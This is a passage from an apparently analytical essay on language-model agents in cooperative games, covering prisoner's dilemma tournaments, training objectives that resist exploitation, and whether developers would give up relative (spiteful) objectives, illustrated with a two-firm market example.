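Recent experiments suggest that language models can cooperate without being easily exploited. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports a tournament in which language-model agents played the iterated prisoner's dilemma against 240 established strategies. The models did as well as the best of these strategies, and sometimes better. They tended not to defect first, retaliated against defection and were forgiving. They also adapted quickly when an opponent changed strategy mid-match.

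The models' success may not carry over to less familiar games. People have written a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma and tit for tat, so the models may have learned the right behaviour from text. The established strategies were also not designed to exploit language models. An opponent trained against one particular model, as AlphaStar's exploiters were, would be a harder test.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) treats resistance to exploitation as a goal of training. It defines a robust agent as one that stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other agent is not cooperating, because rational opponents will exploit an agent that always cooperates. The paper aims for strategies that protect the agent and also benefit the group by giving other agents a reason to cooperate. This is close to the definition of a partner, and it differs from rewarding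 the model only for total welfare.

Liao and colleagues paid the human players in their negotiation experiment according to the objective being tested, so the experiment cannot show how a model trained on total welfare would fare against a selfish negotiator. To find out, researchers would have to pair the model trained on the absolute objective with the one trained on total welfare and record what each earned.

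### Whether developers would accept the cost

How much strength an agent loses depends on what it is for. In constant-sum games such as StarCraft, replacing a relative payoff with an absolute one changes nothing, so the agent loses no strength. A company that sells an agent to bargain for its customers has good reason to reject an unconditional welfare objective, since an agent trained on it might give the whole profit to the other side. The company has much less reason to reject an agent that cooperates with cooperative opponents and defends itself against others.

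The two-firm market gives a rough estimate of what a firm gains or loses by switching from a relative to an absolute objective. When objectives are visible, the firm loses 2 points against an absolute rival but gains 9 against a relative one, so switching is a net gain unless more than about 82% of its rivals are absolute. When objectives are hidden and rivals expect an ordinary competitor, switching is a gain whatever the mix of rivals, because the extra output from a relative objective lowers the firm's own profit without making its rivals produce less.

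A developer that is paid for rank would still use the relative objective. Liu and colleagues wanted their football agents to win, and a firm trying to drive a competitor out of business might accept a lower profit to do so. Developers could also all agree to stop using relative objectives, which would raise each firm's profit from 0 to 16 in the market. But once the others had stopped, a firm could gain 2 points by visibly returning to a relative objective, so the agreement would need a way to check how each developer trains its agents.

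Macé and colleagues accept that developers will want evidence that reducing spite does not make agents much less competitive. A useful test would measure an agent's margin against each opponent, its average score against a varied set of opponents, and the most an opponent trained to exploit it can gain. Tit for tat would look weak if judged by margin alone.
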